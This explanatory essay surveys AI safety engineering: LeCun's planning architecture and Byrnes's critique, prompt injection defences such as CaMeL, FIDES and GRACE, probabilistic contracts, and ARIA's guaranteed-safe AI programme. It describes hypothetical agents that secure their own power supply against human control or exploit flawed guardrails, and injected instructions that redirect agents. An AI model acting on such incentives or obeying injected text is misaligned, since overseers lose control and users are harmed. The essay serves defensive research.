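
In symbols, the planner looks for actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

C_task(s_T) + Σₜ C_guard(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

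Here sₜ is the predicted state after t actions and Pred is the world model. C_task measures how far the final state is from the goal. C_guard is the sum of the guardrail terms, which LeCun defines as immutable terms that ensure safety. It applies to every predicted state. As he points out, this is the same procedure as model predictive control, which engineers have long used with hand-written models.

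The full design also includes a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's immediate discomfort, and a critic, which Meta AI describes as a trainable module that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost corresponds roughly to checkmate, which is fixed by the rules, and the critic to Stockfish's network, which has learned to estimate outcomes beyond the search.

The 2022 paper gives only brief suggestions for what the intrinsic cost should contain. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, collected them in his 2023 critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. For a robot, the cost would rise with dangerous heat, excessive force on its joints or a low battery. It would fall when the robot stood up, encountered something new, received praise or perceived joy in nearby people.

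LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour could then drift. However, his design also lets a configurator module adjust the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times. If the configurator could reduce the cost assigned to human pain, keeping the formula fixed would offer little protection.

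The guardrails raise a similar question, because LeCun describes them as both costs and constraints. Suppose a robot is carrying a tray past someone in a corridor. Waiting for the person to move adds 8 to the task cost, and brushing past them adds 5 to the guardrail cost. If the planner minimises the sum, the robot brushes past. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would fix this case, and so would a rule that rejects any plan with a guardrail cost above some threshold. Both remedies work only if the guardrail detects the person.

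Long plans bring a further problem, which LeCun raises against language models. They write one piece of text at a time, and if each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1% and n is 100, the result is about 37%. The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. But it applies equally to LeCun's own planner, whose world model takes its own predictions as input, as in free-running simulation of the tanks. His design reduces the problem by replanning often and by using several levels of world model, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top-level plan is to get to the airport and take a flight, and the lower-level plans cover getting down to the street and finding a taxi.

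### What researchers have built

Most of the finished work concerns perception and world models. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) presents V-JEPA 2, a model that learned without labels from a million hours of video and a million images. Models of this type predict an abstract representation of the missing or future parts of a scene instead of every pixel.

Assran and colleagues, who built V-JEPA 2 at Meta, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that also takes a robot's actions as input. They gave a robot arm a picture of the desired result, and the planner looked for actions whose predicted result had a representation closest to the picture's. The arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts.

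That is good evidence that a robot can plan with a learned world model, but not that it can do so safely, because the goal was only a distance between two lists of numbers. LeCun's 2026 diagrams include guardrail terms, but he doesn't describe any test of them or of the social drives from the 2022 paper. He says AMI Labs is building agents that plan this way and that the agents should be "controllable and safe", and he calls the complete architecture a long-term vision.

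The language-conditioned safety filters for robots come closer to a test because they also apply a constraint to a learned representation. They prevented only some of the collisions.

### Harm has to be read from learned numbers

Stockfish's code for checkmate takes the squares of the pieces as input, and a braking filter for a car needs only distance and speed. A rule against hurting people has no comparable input. In LeCun's design, the guardrail receives a list of numbers from a trained network. Nobody has assigned meanings to the individual numbers, so an engineer can't use them to write a formula for pain. The practical alternative is to train another network to recognise pain from the numbers and then freeze it. The guardrail would then be immutable, as LeCun requires, but nobody could read it.

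The frozen guardrail also depends on the perception network staying the same. For example, the guardrail may have learned to respond to a high value of the 17th number because that usually means someone is in pain. If perception keeps learning, the 17th number may come to represent something else. The unchanged guardrail would then penalise the wrong thing, much as the Mars probe's navigation software treated pound-seconds as newton-seconds. In the discussion below his critique, Byrnes asks how an immutable cost is supposed to work with a representation that changes.

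Engineers could freeze perception as well, but then the agent could not learn to recognise anything new. They could instead retrain the guardrail after each update, though the agent's safety would then depend on how well they retrained it.

Some information may never reach the guardrail. LeCun's world models can ignore irrelevant or unpredictable details, which he considers an advantage. What a model treats as irrelevant depends on what it learned to predict. A flinch or a change in tone of voice is brief and hard to predict, so the model might learn to discard it, and no later component could recover it. Nobody has demonstrated this possible weakness in V-JEPA 2.

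The planner also needs scores for predicted future states, so a guardrail that recognised pain perfectly could still fail. If the world model wrongly predicted that a person would step out of the way, the guardrail would detect no injury in the predicted state.

### Searching through many plans finds the errors

A planner makes errors in a guardrail more dangerous than their average rate suggests. Suppose that the planner considers 10,000 harmful plans, and that the guardrail scores each one as safe with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is

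1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

and on average ten do.

Whether the planner picks one of the ten depends on how well they do the task. Suppose it also considers 10,000 harmless plans, all of which pass, and harm is unrelated to performance. The best of the 10,010 remaining plans then has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But harmful plans may do well because they take shortcuts, such as pushing people aside to cross a crowded room. If every harmful plan does the task better than every harmless one, the planner will pick a harmful plan whenever at least one passes, which is almost always.

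The guardrail's error rate would have to fall to about one in a million to leave only a 1% chance that any harmful plan gets through. To be 95% confident of that rate, testers would have to try about three million harmful plans and see no errors. If the planner considered a thousand times as many plans, the error rate would have to be another thousand times lower.

Real errors are not independent. A guardrail that fails to recognise people in wheelchairs will misjudge thousands of similar plans and may get thousands of others right, so the chance that an unsafe plan gets through could be far below 99.995%. However, LeCun wants every cost module to be differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. A planner that uses these calculations to improve its plans is more efficient than one that tries plans at random, but they can also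 lead it straight to a plan that the guardrail misjudges. Researchers use the same technique to construct images that fool a classifier.

A chess engine's search also exploits its network's errors, by steering towards positions that the network overrates. The engine then scores lower in test games, and the developers reject the network. Developers have no comparable score for the harm done by an agent that works among people, and the agent may do serious harm before anyone notices the error.

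LeCun acknowledges part of the difficulty in his 2023 list of problems to solve, which includes planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where predictions are uncertain. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing plans unlike anything in the agent's experience, but he doesn't know how to make this work, because the simplest versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

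### Byrnes's critique and LeCun's answers

The first of Byrnes's two main objections to the 2022 paper is that several of its suggested costs work against human control. If an agent's cost rises when its battery runs low, and people might decide not to recharge it, the plan with the lowest cost may be to secure its own power supply. Costs for pain and boredom create similar incentives. He thinks deleting these three costs would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

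Byrnes's second objection is that the paper has only a few phrases about the drives meant to make an agent kind. He guesses that an engineer might implement them by having people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy or pain. The engineer would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost.

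An agent could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, since they would seem happy and might keep thanking it. It could also make videos with strange textures that happen to produce high scores. Byrnes separates two sources of error. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike those the agent has tried. In both cases, the agent's search looks for the cases they get wrong.

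Byrnes has no experiment to support this, and he says LeCun may have had a different implementation in mind. The heroin plan also requires an agent far more capable than an arm that moves cups. But the underlying problem can also arise in less capable agents. Training one of the self-driving car planners to raise an incomplete score made it go the wrong way more often.

In his July 2023 lecture, LeCun answers common questions about risk but does not mention Byrnes. He proposes solving the alignment problem through trial and error and tests in sandboxes, which are closed environments where mistakes do no harm. He adds that people already know how to design objectives for human and superhuman entities: "It's called law making". He rejects the fear that robots will take over, arguing that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that objective-driven systems will be subservient to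 humans.

The reply about domination doesn't address Byrnes's argument. The agent with the low battery has no drive to dominate anyone. It secures its power supply only because doing so keeps another cost low.

The comparison with law is better, since legislatures write objectives for companies that are more capable than any single person. Companies also find loopholes, but courts can interpret a rule and legislatures can amend it. An agent with a fixed cost function would have neither remedy while it was running, although its engineers could change the function between versions.

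Stockfish's developers improve their networks by trial and error, and the same method will certainly remove many faults from a robot. Byrnes doubts that it will be enough for robots, because fixing one plan that fools a network leaves countless others. He would also halt the rest of the programme until someone has solved the design of the intrinsic cost, because he thinks engineers who solve every other part first will know how to build capable agents before they know how to build safe ones. LeCun treats costs as one problem among many and expects human-level AI to take years or decades. They disagree mainly about whether dangerous errors will show up early, in systems too weak to do much damage.

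Byrnes concedes that human kindness suggests a solution exists, but he doesn't consider this conclusive, since kindness may depend on growing up with a human body in a human community. He also thinks the architecture has an advantage for safety research because its world model and critic are separate. Researchers therefore know where each one is and what it is for, even if they can't interpret its contents. One reader replied that the labels could mislead, because the planner and the critic might develop their own partial models of the world. The same problem occurred in grey-box models when a flexible network learned effects that the equations were supposed to describe.

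### Rewards in training and goals at run time

A written goal can affect an agent while it trains, while it acts, or both. The reward for moving towards the joey in Kangaroo and the penalties that shaped the self-driving planner TerraZero applied only during training. Editing one of these formulas afterwards would not change the agent's behaviour until someone retrained it.

By contrast, an edit to a goal that the agent consults at run time takes effect with the next decision. Stockfish contains both kinds of goal. Suppose stalemate, which is now a draw, became a win for the side that causes it. A programmer could change one rule in the code, and the engine would immediately start playing for any stalemate within reach of its search. But the network would go on rating positions under the old rule, because its training data came from games in which stalemate was a draw. In endgames where stalemate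 lay beyond the search, the engine would keep misjudging positions until the developers trained a new network on games played under the new rule.

LeCun's critic would lag behind in the same way. If engineers corrected the intrinsic cost, the planner would apply the correction to every state it predicted, but the critic's estimates of the more distant future would still reflect the old cost.

His design can also turn a run-time goal into a training goal. Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes using the agent's best plans to train a policy that picks actions without planning. If the policy acts alone, no component checks its actions against the guardrails, and it will avoid harm only as reliably as it learned to from those plans. LeCun also suggests using the policy only to give the planner a starting point. The planner would then still calculate the guardrail costs before the agent acted, and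 an engineer could change a guardrail without first retraining the policy.

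## Language-model agents with plans, permissions and norms written as code

LeCun's guardrails would have to detect harm from a list of numbers that people cannot interpret. Rules are easier to write for a language-model agent that acts by calling other programs, because its actions already have names and labelled inputs. For example, an email tool takes a recipient, a subject and a message, so a rule can refer directly to the recipient.

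Anyone can write an email or a web page, and a language model receives that text in the same stream as its user's request. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in the text and hopes that the agent will carry it out. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model follow the instructions in one piece of text and ignore those in another. He also thinks that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is not good enough, since attackers will look for the 1% that get through.

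### A program written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a different defence in 2025, in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, extends a design that Willison had published two years earlier. It has three parts:

- The planning model is a language model that sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing any of the emails, files or web pages that the program will handle.
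- The reading model is a language model that picks out facts from this untrusted material. It cannot use any tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It records where each value came from and applies written policies before each use of a tool.

In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The name of the document and Bob's address are both in the meeting notes. The planning model might write:

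```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = read(notes, "document Bob asked for")
address  = read(notes, "Bob's email address")
document = fetch(name)
send(document, to=address)
```

The interpreter fetches the notes and gives them to the reading model, which returns a name and an address. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward every file to a stranger, only the reading model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. The instruction also cannot add a step to the program, because the program was complete before the system opened the notes.

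But the instruction might lead the reading model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, a flaw in Willison's earlier design. CaMeL addresses it by tracking provenance. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. A policy might allow an email only if the address comes from the user or a list of known contacts. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter asks the user for approval.

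People write the policies and the interpreter, but the planning model writes a new program for each request, much as a network filled in the table-clearing robot's goal. The program is also readable and runs as written.

The separation may also help with privacy. Willison points out that reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planning model would then never see the notes.

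### What the policies cost

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel accounts, and a set of attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL performs comparably to an ordinary agent on the tasks. In later reruns, CaMeL performed considerably worse once its policies were turned on.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on the 16 banking tasks, with and without its policies. The number of attacks varies because some runs did not finish.

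| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

With only 16 different tasks, each percentage is uncertain by more than 20 points either way, but the drop was large for both models. The policies did stop the five attacks that had still succeeded in 622 runs. The fixed program had already defeated most of the others. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a step that the user's task would never include.

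This may make the policies look less worthwhile than they are, because the benchmark is older than CaMeL and its attacks were not designed to beat it. An attacker who knew the design would target the addresses and amounts that pass through an otherwise correct program, and only the policies protect those.

Two other groups ran CaMeL on all 97 tasks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. With no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 tasks, got 22 wrong and blocked 26. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed 29 tasks and its own system completed 59. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

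For comparison, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 97 tasks without any defence. Four completed between 73% and 89% of the tasks, and the fifth completed 23%.

CaMeL is also expensive to run because it uses more tokens, the pieces of text by which providers usually charge. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an undefended agent.

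People also have more work to do, since somebody must write and update the policies, and users must approve whatever the policies cannot settle. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both burdens. A user who has approved fifty harmless emails may approve the next one without reading it, and the policy then gives no protection even though it runs as written.

The value of these safeguards depends partly on how well models resist attacks without them. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1, but none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. They caution that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance. In a large public competition where people could adapt their attacks, no leading model resisted every attack.

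### Plans that meet surprises

A program written in advance can respond only to what its planner anticipated. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by running CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialist agents. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Its policies were turned off during the test, so they did not cause the drop.

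Most failures happened because it became clear that an extra step was needed only after a tool returned its result. In several runs, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, so it returned data for nearby dates. An ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution, but the coordinating agent's program had no step to check for it and continued with the wrong data.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens, such as one with a cookie pop-up or an already open browser. The average program had 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo, compared with 213 lines and about 40 branches for screen use. Roughly half of the screen-use plan was fallbacks that did not run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday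 computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before each action.

Planning one step at a time would allow more flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which calls its planner again after each step but hides untrusted results from it. No attack succeeded with policies on, while 152 succeeded against a basic planner without them. FIDES also completed more tasks than the basic planner under the same policies, except in the travel account.

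### Gaps between agents and in the tracking

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated them. An instruction hidden in the database could not change the database agent's program or the coordinator's. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added a step for the attacker.

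Each agent had worked as designed, but the interface between them did not pass on the tag marking the text as untrusted. NASA lost a Mars probe to the same kind of interface fault.

Their remedy gives every request between agents two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data with its tags, which the receiving program can use but the receiving planner cannot see. In tests with five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeLs and none with the two channels. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

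The tracking inside a single agent has gaps too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter tags a changed value only if the change takes place. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the flag doesn't change, so it keeps its public tag even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer text could make it count as trusted.

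Garby and colleagues wrote a new programming language for agents and used a proof checker to verify how it handles tags. Their agent completed between 65% and 75% of the banking tasks with its policies on, about twice CaMeL's rate. However, it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so part of the gain may come from fewer restrictions.

### Rules about the whole plan

Each of CaMeL's policies applies to a single tool call, so they cannot naturally express a rule such as "every ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added a check of the complete program before it runs. Their software maps the program's possible paths, then searches for one that breaks a rule written in temporal logic, the notation used for shielding. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model and prompts it for a new program.

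Nikolaou and colleagues tested their new check on an agent that handles security alerts. The agent could isolate a computer from the network only after confirming which computer was affected and getting human approval. They wrote seven rules and, for each, a program that broke it. The new check caught all seven programs, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The rules were meant to be ones CaMeL could not enforce, so the experiment shows what kinds of rules the new check can express, but not how often real plans break them.

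Checking a program before it runs avoids wasted work, but some facts are available only at run time. The software could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo; the other six depended on information such as who could read a file at that moment. The software may also reject safe programs, because it treats every doubtful value as untrusted and assumes a loop may repeat any number of times. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests replacing Python with a purpose-built language that has simple conditions and limited loops, which would make such analysis easier.

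A rule written in formal notation may still not cover every situation. One of the seven rules requires the agent to isolate the computer on every possible path. Taken literally, it rejects a sensible program that isolates the computer if the alert is real and closes the case if it is a false alarm.

Another rule, described as "Human approval before strong action", checks only whether the agent has requested approval. If the person refuses, the rule still permits the action unless the approval tool stops the program. Somebody reading the English description would probably miss this.

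### Correct steps with false content

In one banking task, the agent must read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the file with a different payment request, the agent can follow the right program, use the right tool and still pay the wrong person. In 1,296 attacked runs of the agent that Garby and colleagues built, only two attacks succeeded, both in this way.

Provenance cannot distinguish an honest bill from a forged one because both come from the same file. A policy that forbids all payments based on files stops the forgery but also makes the honest task impossible. Garby and colleagues instead let the planning model "endorse" a value by stating in the program that it may be used despite its source. Without endorsement, the forged payments did not go through, but task success with one model fell from 75% to 62.5%. Because endorsements appear in the program,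 a reviewer can at least see where the agent relied on an untrusted file.

Screen-using agents face a related attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker cannot add a step to the program but can disguise something on the screen so that the program takes a branch written for another situation. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the web page's underlying code and asking a second vision model whether it agreed with the first. An attacker could exploit weaknesses in both checks, and the researchers expect any such defence to be probabilistic.

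Written policies help less when an agent works by clicking on a screen, because a click at the same point might log in or delete a file. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) instead checks the web requests that a click produces against approved lists of a site's operations. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free text. Permissions meant for another part of the task may also remain available if the agent enters a branch that nobody foresaw.

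### GRACE and its logic of reasons

CaMeL's rules mostly concern where information comes from and where it may go. Many norms concern other things, such as respecting a patient's wishes or preventing harm, and developers often write these into a language model's instructions. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Craft to Constitution*, warn that this is fragile, since a small edit to make an agent sound more professional could also change how it sorts support tickets. They propose putting the rules in a separate program that governs the model.

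Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose such a separation for moral norms. GRACE has three modules:

1. The moral module works out which types of action are permissible and gives its reasons.
2. The decision module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action to serve its goal within those limits.
3. The guard checks that the chosen action belongs to a permissible type, and blocks it if not.

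A "moral advisor" outside the system, such as a supervisor or a committee, can object to an action and say what the agent should have done and why.

The moral module uses a logic in which rules have exceptions. A rule has the form

P(X) → φ(X)

where P(X) is a fact that counts as a reason and φ(X) is a type of action. A ranking determines which rule wins when two of them conflict. A defeated rule stays in the system and applies again in the next case where nothing outranks it.

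Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules. Rule 1 requires it to protect private information. Rule 2, which outranks rule 1, requires it to follow the patient's explicit wishes.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Rule 1 applies because the patient's location is private, and rule 2 does not apply because the patient has expressed no wish. The only permissible type of action is to protect the location, so the assistant cannot tell the emergency services where to go and does nothing.

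The moral advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this duty as rule 3 and ranks it above rule 1, which had applied in the case. The agent has learned a norm in a form that people can read and dispute, but only after failing to help the first patient. Developers could try to find such gaps by testing invented cases, though they would have to think of the right ones.

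In the next case, the patient writes the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Rule 3 defeats rule 1, so privacy no longer prevents a report. But nobody has ranked rule 3 against rule 2, and the assistant cannot both report the risk and leave the patient alone.

The moral module therefore passes on both options as permissible, and the decision module chooses between them. Jahn and colleagues note that a neural network can weigh how serious the risk is and whether help is likely to arrive in time. That may be the best available judgement, but it means the written norms do not decide the hardest question in the example. If the decision module chooses to report, the guard can still check that the call goes to an emergency number.

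Evidence for GRACE is limited so far. Two proof-of-concept programs exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are developing a full version and plan to measure how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it follows the norms, and whether real overseers can give it useful advice.

### Conflicts and words that need judgement

GRACE avoids a deadlock by treating conflicting duties as alternatives. A filter that must satisfy every rule at once would have no permitted action in the second case. It could refuse to act, but for the therapy assistant, refusing amounts to following the patient's wish. CaMeL can ask the user to decide, which works when the question is about an unfamiliar email address but not when the user is the patient whose safety is in question.

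The developers could settle the conflict by ranking rule 3 above rule 2, but the ranking applies to whole rules, so the assistant would then override a patient's wishes about slight risks as well as grave ones. They could split rule 3 by severity, but they would then have to define severity.

CaMeL's rules are easier to apply than GRACE's in this respect, because ordinary software can look up whether an address came from the user's own request. GRACE's rules require a judgement about whether a message reveals a foreseeable risk of harm. In practice, a learned model would have to make that judgement, since a list of words would not be enough to interpret patients who may joke, exaggerate or hint.

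Errors in that judgement can make a good rule produce mostly wrong results. Suppose one message in 1,000 reveals a serious risk, and the model recognises 95% of these but also flags 1% of harmless messages. In 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 serious ones and wrongly flag 999 others. If the assistant reported every flagged message, more than nine in ten reports would disclose private information for no reason, even though rule 3 worked as written.

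Nikolaou and colleagues have the model translate a user's request into a formal requirement by choosing from a short list of forms, such as "A must happen before B". Ordinary code then rejects any reference to a tool that does not exist. This prevents nonsensical requirements, but it does not ensure that a requirement matches what the user wanted, such as the right order for A and B.

### Contracts between layers

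If each component will sometimes be wrong, engineers can use an assume-guarantee contract to state how often and under what conditions. The contract specifies what the component will deliver if certain assumptions hold, and a probabilistic contract also specifies the minimum probability that it will do so. The guarantee of one layer then becomes an assumption of the next.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents that use language models. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms, bring water to anyone who needs it and avoid disturbing people during rest periods.

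The first layer checks the plan before the robot looks at anything. It would reject a plan that left out the water or took a camera through a bathroom. The next layer compares the plan with the current state of the building. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows the robot to use a dimly lit corridor if it drives slowly. The last layer monitors the robot's movements as it drives, with methods such as the barrier functions in collision filters.

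Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace the three, because the necessary information arrives at different times. For example, nobody can tell from the caregiver's request that room 15 is closed today. This is a good argument for checking at several stages, but it does not require three separate programs. They accept that a single component could do the job if it reproduced the same stages internally.

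The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(plan) × P(place, given plan) × P(movement, given both)

If each factor is 99%, the product is about 97%. If engineers know only how often each guarantee holds overall, and not whether failures tend to coincide, the probability that all three hold is at least the sum of the three figures minus 2, which is again 97% here. If each guarantee held only 60% of the time, this minimum would be negative and therefore useless.

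A figure of 97% still means about 30 failures in 1,000 tasks, so each layer has to be very reliable. The figure also applies only to the mix of cases used to measure it. An attacker looks for the cases that fail, which was Willison's objection to a 99% detector. CaMeL's fixed program does not depend on such a figure, but these contracts do, so they are better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping attacks.

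Bensalem and colleagues list three open problems. The first is how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's records, in which each step depends on the one before. The second is how to make the contracts weaken gradually, rather than fail all at once, when conditions drift from those in the tests. The third is how to extend the method to several agents working together.

A contract can also fail because an assumption is false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) discusses tests in which models were told they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A rule that allowed break-ins only inside a simulation would give no protection in such a test if it relied on what the models had been told. The second layer in the care-robot design is meant to check such claims against the world, and a similar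 layer here could test whether the models' computers can reach an outside address.

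## Checking an AI's proposals against a written model of the world

The contracts for the care robot cover one layer at a time. A more ambitious proposal asks for a mathematical guarantee about all of an AI system's effects that matter for safety, before anyone acts on its output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build such a system from three components:

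- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a program that produces evidence, ideally a proof, that an output meets the specification according to the world model.

Shields, which filter the actions of learning agents, already combine these components on a small scale. If the verifier shows that a proposed output is safe, people can use it without knowing how the learned system produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable agent, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for winning, but they accept that this may vary between fields.

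"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing is not enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, but the figure fell below 0.4% once engineers had a deeper theory. On the paper's scale for verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, a standard set of tests rates a 2. Strong guarantees start at 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

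### What a certificate asserts

Suppose that a learned controller for the upper water tank proposes to run the pump for 150 seconds. The specification is that the water must stay below the rim, at 100 cm. According to the world model, the tank now holds at most 60 cm of water, the pump raises the level by at most 0.2 cm per second, and no other water enters. The highest possible level is then

60 + 0.2 × 150 = 90 cm

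The verifier can therefore issue a certificate that the water will stay below the rim for 150 seconds, for every starting level up to 60 cm and every pumping rate up to 0.2 cm per second.

This world model ignores the drain, so it overestimates the level. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of caution in this way where possible. As a result, the verifier will reject some safe plans. For example, if the controller proposes 250 seconds, the calculated level is 110 cm and the verifier rejects the plan, even though the drain might have kept the real level below the rim.

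Even with a certificate, the real tank can overflow if the world model is wrong. For example, if someone has fitted a stronger pump that adds 0.3 cm per second, the level can reach 105 cm even though every step of the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup controller ready to take over. They also suggest certificates that expire, after which the system must either pass a new check or move to a safe state.

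### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put this idea into practice, with Dalrymple as director. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its original aim, described in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), was a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* described a plan to contain the most advanced AI in a secure facility and release only narrower applications that came with guarantees. One organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning.

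ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It called off the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the needed skills anyway. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that people could use advanced AI more safely through a gatekeeper than through an ordinary chat service. That plan assumed that companies might not release high-risk models openly, which ARIA now considers false. Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, has succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become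 less likely.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its main planned product is an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A funding call with a deadline of 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to test those components by attacking them.

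The programme page highlights results from one team, which interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test applications, so this is still groundwork for a certified system. ARIA's changes of plan are weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work, because ARIA abandoned the gatekeeper before commissioning it.

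### Cheaper proofs

Software is a good place to start because a program is already a mathematical object. The world model can be small, perhaps only a description of the allowed inputs and of what an attacker can do. The main obstacle has been the effort of writing proofs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The work gave real protection, since seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks in a DARPA programme whose test systems included a crewed helicopter. But Ammann notes that the effort of proving has tended to scale badly with the size of the system.

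This work is taking less effort because language models can do part of it. Programmers who use Dafny, a language for writing verified software, often have to add logical hints to guide its verifier. The Dafny article describes a tool that uses a language model to add these hints automatically. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code completed many difficult proof steps by itself but still needed an expert as a "project manager".

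The protection a proof gives depends on what it proves. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification describes. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error would rule out a serious class of faults, but the program could still return wrong answers.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a mistaken proof does no harm. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. It is also harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case.

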